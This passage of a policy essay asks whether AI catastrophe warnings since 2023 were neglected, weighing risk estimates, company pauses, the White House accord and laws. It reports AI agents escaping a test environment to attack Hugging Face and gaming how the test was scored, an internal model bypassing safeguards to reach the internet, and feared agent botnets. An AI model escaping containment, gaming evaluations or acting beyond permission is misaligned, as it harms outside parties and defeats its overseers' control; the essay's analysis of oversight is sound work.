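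The truth must lie in between, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks amounted to three independent dangers with a 20 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 49 per cent. If the experts' figures were also ten times too high, which the comparison with forecasting platforms does not rule out, the chance would be about 6 per cent. So the panel's answers are compatible with a catastrophe being either probable or unlikely.

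The case for calling an AI catastrophe probable is stronger over a longer period. A steady 20 per cent risk every five years comes to 59 per cent over twenty, a reasonable period for someone planning a power grid. But few people expect AI to stay the same for twenty years, so the assumption of a steady risk is weaker here than for earthquakes.

The threshold also treats very unequal harms as equivalent. At the roughly 8 million dollars per death implied by the study of Germany's reactors, a million deaths would cost 8 trillion dollars, 80 times the financial threshold. A hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and less than Evergrande alone had borrowed. Saeri and colleagues first set the figure at 10 billion dollars but raised it after a trial because some harms already cost more than that every year. They also warn that experts may have concentrated on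 whichever kind of harm was easiest to measure. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a very expensive year for banks, so the results don't show how likely a million deaths would be.

An AI-related loss of 100 billion dollars within a decade or two is therefore a plausible grey rhino, and it is visible because people can already measure the cost of cybercrime. But the probability of such a loss doesn't show that an AI disaster killing a million people is also probable.

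### Agents acting without permission

The third, more modest claim is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will do serious harm by acting without authorisation. A usable threshold for "serious" is the middle level of Saeri and colleagues' scale, "substantial", which begins at one casualty or a million dollars in losses.

The evidence includes events as well as opinions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania, an outside investigation found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to game it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening and that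 other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

If agents break into three outside organisations a year and one break-in in ten does at least a million dollars of damage, the chance of at least one such loss within five years is 79 per cent. If only one in a hundred is that costly, the chance is 14 per cent. One in ten seems more realistic, because an intrusion can easily cost a large company a million dollars in investigation and repairs, and companies are giving agents more work every month. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, so they had a reason and the skills to break in that an agent booking flights would lack. But companies will also use capable hacking agents outside tests, to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and those agents could stray in the same way.

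This danger is probable and visible, at least to the companies that build and test the agents. Its impact is harder to judge, because losing $1 million could ruin a small firm but would hardly matter to a government. The next level of harm on the scale starts at $100 million, and the July attack is much weaker evidence that agents will cause damage that large.

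## Whether the AI warnings have been neglected since 2023

A probable and visible danger isn't a grey rhino if people are handling it competently. Those able to act on AI are mainly the executives of a few companies, who could change or slow their work, and the governments that could make them do so. Many of them have said publicly how bad things could get, so one can compare what they have done with the harm they have said is possible.

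### What the companies did

After the letters of 2023, the leading AI companies adopted safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities each company will test for and the safeguards it will need before going further. This lets a company choose its response before it needs one. Anthropic's framework included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

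A trigger does little if the people it binds can rewrite it, and Anthropic rewrote this one while its models were becoming more capable. It had a serious reason. If one careful company stops and the rest carry on, the less careful companies will have the most capable models. The Argentine banks faced the same problem over the write-off.

When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, according to The Indian Express (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be well above Saeri and colleagues'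 threshold for a catastrophic loss, 100 billion dollars.

By early September, Anthropic had joined OpenAI in temporarily halting some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies to limit the pace of progress together, and the United States to seek an agreement with China. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026). Amodei's essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and The Indian Express reports that over a thousand AI company employees have called for a slowdown.

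Later that month, one of OpenAI's internal models bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, so the first halt had not solved the problem. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). OpenAI has since said that it also paused evaluating them, and that this came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

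On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make later models more capable.

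By the marks of Wucker's stages, Anthropic is muddling, because it admits a very large loss and does less than its own chief executive recommends. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait. (The comparison is rough, because the law would apply only to large jumps in capability.)

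The best evidence against this placement is that Anthropic delayed its training before anything went wrong with the new model, moved staff and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. A company that can't bind its rivals may be doing as much as it sensibly can alone. But according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic hasn't fully kept its easiest promise, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi thinks the companies are protecting their intellectual property.

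OpenAI is closer to diagnosis. Although its September pause looks like panic, stopping a training run is easy to reverse, like closing a lane of the bridge while engineers inspect it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would raise the limits as safety techniques improve, and require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one.

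The evidence against placing OpenAI in the diagnosis stage is that its plan lacks details needed to put it into practice. *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, in Diario TI, reports that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. A council at that stage has priced remedies and a date for choosing one, while OpenAI so far has only a principle and a way of measuring.

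The heads of the other large companies also admit the danger. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the summer's incidents early warning shots and said that major ones could come as soon as 2027. Hassabis wants an international body to assess and certify powerful systems, while Elon Musk wants companies to test one another's models. Neither arrangement exists, so "muddling" seems to describe their companies. However, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in September in promising the White House that they would submit to outside audits, which counts against that label.

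### What the US government did

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and for the next year and a half most American action came from the states. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

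The White House has tried to stop some states from going further. A Utah bill would have required published safety plans and reports of incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the administration wrote to the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a house committee without dissent, but it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. One primary can't show that voters wanted the bill, but sponsoring it didn't stop him from winning.

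In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

That month Trump also set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire independent auditors, and have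 a board committee at each company enforce repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Under the accord, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House said they wanted the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report.

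The White House is in denial about the risk of losing human control of AI. Trump doesn't share the fear that AI could escape control, and he says its development can't be slowed, according to iDNES.cz. In March 2026 his administration sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. AP lists its aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use the technology. AP's list doesn't include preventing catastrophe, although even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of a 0.12 per cent chance of an existential disaster implies a very large expected loss.

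The White House is muddling on hacking by AI agents, because the accord acknowledges the danger but leaves the companies to police themselves. Clayton, the AI czar, is the best evidence against calling this muddling or neglect. He said on television on 17 October that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat", after reports that Anthropic's agents had sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests. His task force is considering whether to make companies report such incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If it recommends compulsory reporting and Trump agrees, "diagnosis" would be a fairer description. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is also investigating several AI companies.

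Congress has looked more alarmed. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. But panic in Wucker's sense leads to a hasty decision, and Congress was muddling instead. By early December members of both parties had drafted several bills, and AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

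Part of the reason is that some incoming committee leaders want to protect their own jurisdiction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have lobbied against a special House panel on AI. Meanwhile, a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset has given momentum to bills restricting chip exports. Those restrictions may be sensible, but they wouldn't have stopped an American company's AI agents from attacking another company. Politicians under pressure often act on whatever is most visible, and a spy scandal is easier to follow than a failure in a computer test.

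Voters may have responded more to data centres than to warnings about AI safety, because they can see a data centre and its effect on electricity bills but can't see a safety test. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres.

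The best evidence against calling Congress a muddler is that its members are about to change. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she co-wrote with a Republican, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new ones. Her co-author hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill.

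### What other governments did

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models, and the United States and several other countries created institutes of their own. This work counts as diagnosis because the staff look for dangerous abilities and test whether safeguards work. That label is open to doubt because the British institute depends on companies' cooperation and can't stop a release. Its work will start to resemble the council's fourth study of the same girders if it keeps finding faults that nobody has the power to correct.

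The European Union has come closest to action, and no other measure described here has legal force comparable to its AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. However, the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Having these powers is also not yet a response on the scale of the danger, and a few months is too short a time to judge how the Commission will use them.

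China's government is the hardest to place. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in September 2026 and agreed that safety measures were necessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can limit the damage after an incident but does little to prevent one, so on this evidence both governments are muddling. Each can use the other as a reason to wait. The fairest objection is that officials of rival powers must be able to talk before they can agree on limits, which would make the hotline a first step toward action.

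### Ignored, proportionate or excessive

Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who once worked on design ethics at Google, thinks governments are failing to hear the warnings. He told NBC that signs of AI systems acting on their own deserve to be taken as seriously as the intelligence warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The comparison holds in that both sets of warnings were strategic rather than tactical.

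The comparison works less well for what happened next. Officials received the 2001 warnings in secret and could suppress them, while many of the AI warnings come from chief executives in public essays. Several companies have since stopped work to their own disadvantage, and Harris himself called the plan for outside evaluators a step in the right direction. But companies and governments did ignore the main request of the March 2023 letter, a six-month pause.

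Amodei thinks it was right to ignore calls for a slowdown in 2023. He writes that a slowdown then "made little sense" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models can teach researchers a lot about what can go wrong, so a delay of a year or two would now be useful.

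The argument is good when applied to training, although Amodei was running a company that a pause would have stopped. It doesn't justify the slow pace of everything else. Even without a dangerous model to study, governments could have written rules for reporting incidents, trained independent auditors and given a regulator the power to block a release. If those arrangements had existed by July 2026, OpenAI might not have learned from its victim that its agents were loose, and regulators would have had a procedure ready. By this standard, governments neglected preparation between 2023 and 2026, whether or not it was wrong to keep training.

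The opposite view is that people are overreacting, but the measures taken so far are hard to call excessive, since they have mostly meant a few weeks' delay and auditors' salaries. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use fears about safety to win regulations that act as a "moat" against competitors. Trump considers the industry vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market, according to AP. Both can point out that the July attack hurt nobody.

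The charge is much more plausible for a long halt. A new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to stop all development of the most advanced AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose he is only partly right, and a year's delay would lead to 6 million additional deaths, about a tenth of the world's annual total, but would also remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone alive.

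At the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, the delay would save about 1 million lives on average and lose 6 million. At the concerned group's 20 per cent, it would save about 160 million. The lives saved and lost are equal at a risk of about 0.75 per cent, so anyone who accepts these assumptions and thinks the risk is higher should support a year's delay. The sum leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for delay, and the chance that another country carries on regardless, which would weaken it. Whether a long halt would be an overreaction therefore depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe, which forecasters dispute.

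### The people who warn are also building it

In most of Wucker's cases, one person gives the warning and another ignores it. Glenn Labhart warned Dynegy's board about Enron, and the inspectors warned the council. Amodei and Altman give the warnings about AI and also run the companies that create the danger. Their warnings may therefore be advertising, and it may be impossible to tell which of Wucker's stages they are in, because someone who profits from a danger can sound worried for years.

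*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, applies both doubts to Anthropic's November delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising 81.3 billion dollars, and Amodei published his essay eleven days later. The products that earn money now came out as usual. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after his first essay, and two other models appeared ten days before the share sale. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

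The same post includes the best evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month and that safety measures could cost it revenue. The blogger accepts that the company delayed something because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A prospectus warning also serves the opposite purpose from an advertisement, because it tells buyers how they might lose money.

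The rules that AI executives ask for are also evidence of their motives. If they mainly wanted protection from competitors, they would probably want one light federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded them from lawsuits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal law that lets states pass stricter ones, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. However, a waiting period that applied to every company would preserve the leader's advantage. Anthropic's leaders can sincerely fear the danger and also like the effect on their position.

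Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an early 2026 editorial by Shakeel Hashim, argued that Amodei's proposals were too weak for the dangers he described. Amodei had written that AI might bring out-of-control superintelligence and widespread bioterrorism within a year or two, but proposed to begin with transparency laws. Hashim thought that someone who believed this would ask for much more, and that timid proposals made the warnings easy to dismiss as hype. He also noted that Amodei worried about undemocratic countries having large data centres while letting them invest in his company. By November, Amodei was asking for a regulator that could block training, which brought his proposals closer to his fears, whatever his reasons.

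The danger can be real even though the companies have a profit motive. Hugging Face was a victim and had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Wucker's model also already includes a somewhat similar case, since the Argentine bankers had themselves made the loans that they privately knew would fail. But the objection does show that an executive's statements are poor evidence of his company's stage in the model. Better evidence is a sacrifice that outsiders can verify, such as holding back a finished model, or actually giving evaluators the same access as employees and letting them report what they find.

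### Nobody agrees on the remedy

Calling a danger neglected assumes it has a remedy, and the remedy for superintelligence isn't obvious. The main proposals differ over who should decide and what should happen to a company that fails.

| Proposal | Who decides | What happens if a developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | The companies and the auditors they hire | The board's own committee orders repairs |
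| **OpenAI's limits** | An agreement among developers | OpenAI doesn't specify |
| **Amodei's law** | Public agencies or licensed testers | They can block training or release |
| **Sanders's bill** | Congress | Nobody may build superintelligence at all |

The measure itself is also disputed. OpenAI suggests setting its limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures because they come from OpenAI's own code.

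In *Being Against Handoverism*, Thezvi argues that most AI leaders don't want to hand control to their machines but have no better plan, a position he calls "The Plan is No Plan". The only alternative he finds tolerable is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, companies that continue aren't muddling, because they aren't delaying a remedy they know about. But stopping is itself a remedy, though it has serious drawbacks, and to call it neglect when companies don't stop, one has to argue that stopping is worth those drawbacks. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. More research won't settle this dispute because, like the one over Assad's future in Syria, it is about what people are willing to risk.

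Incident reporting has drawn support despite the disagreement over superintelligence. Altman has called for faster reporting of AI incidents, Amodei wants companies to be required to report serious ones publicly, Clayton's group is considering compulsory reports, and AP lists such reports among the leading proposals in Congress. If reporting cost the whole industry $50 million a year, it would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by just 0.05 percentage points. A reduction of that size is easy to believe, because companies could learn from one another's failures, as airlines do.

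The United States still has no general federal law requiring such reports, three and a half years after the warnings of 2023 and nearly five months after the July attack. This is the clearest case of neglect in the record, because such a law would be inexpensive, widely supported and useful regardless of how likely the worst outcomes are. The White House helped defeat the Utah bill, which would have required reports within 15 days.

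Audits have nearly as much support but are harder to get right. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another for its own use. He doubts that a regulator could write rules for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. Officials who demand audits quickly may get only paperwork, but perfecting the method first may take years.

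### Dangers that change faster than institutions

Wucker's stages fit a threat that stays much the same while people come to terms with it. A bridge corrodes slowly, so a council that takes five years to move from denial to action still faces much the same problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

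The dates bear him out. California passed its law 34 months after ChatGPT appeared. If Congress took as long after the July attack, it would pass a law in May 2029. Amodei's fear of a swarm that could take over the internet refers to some time between March and September 2027, so a law at that speed would come at least 20 months too late. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due at the beginning of February 2027, only about six weeks before the earliest date he gives. (His forecast could easily be wrong, and he has reasons to make it sound urgent, but a delay of even two years would leave little time to spare.)

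A diagnosis can also go out of date. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 1 per cent a month when a government begins a year-long study, and that it doubles every four months. By the end of the study, the chance is 8 per cent a month. If officials then adopt safeguards adequate only for the original risk, they have moved from diagnosis to action but are still muddling. For a danger that grows this quickly, whether an institution's response keeps pace with the threat matters more than which stage the institution has reached.

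There are two reasons not to abandon the model. First, institutions don't always move slowly. The first training halts came within weeks of the July attack and the White House accord within three months, though the accord was quick partly because it required so little. Second, AI differs from a hurricane because the people creating the danger can slow it down. A six-week delay is short, but if every leading company accepted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, regulators would get a pause at each large jump in capability, when they most need one.

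Agreeing on limits beforehand would help more than hurrying through the stages. A regulator with the power to block a model that fails a test doesn't have to persuade Congress again each time a stronger model appears. Amodei's proposed law would create such a power, and the European Commission already has part of it. It is hard to get a government to grant that power before a disaster. Denver7, a Colorado television station, asked Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at a university in Denver, whether people would need a shock like the first use of nuclear weapons before they took AI seriously. "Probably," he said, adding that he hoped it wouldn't kill thousands or millions of people.

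The July attack was already a shock, and it did relatively little harm. It led companies to halt training and politicians to promise laws, much as the Indian Ocean tsunami led FEMA to resume planning for a hurricane in New Orleans. FEMA's planners had eight months before Hurricane Katrina and didn't finish. Anyone who would rather wait for a bigger AI incident is counting on it to get a law passed without doing more damage than people can recover from.
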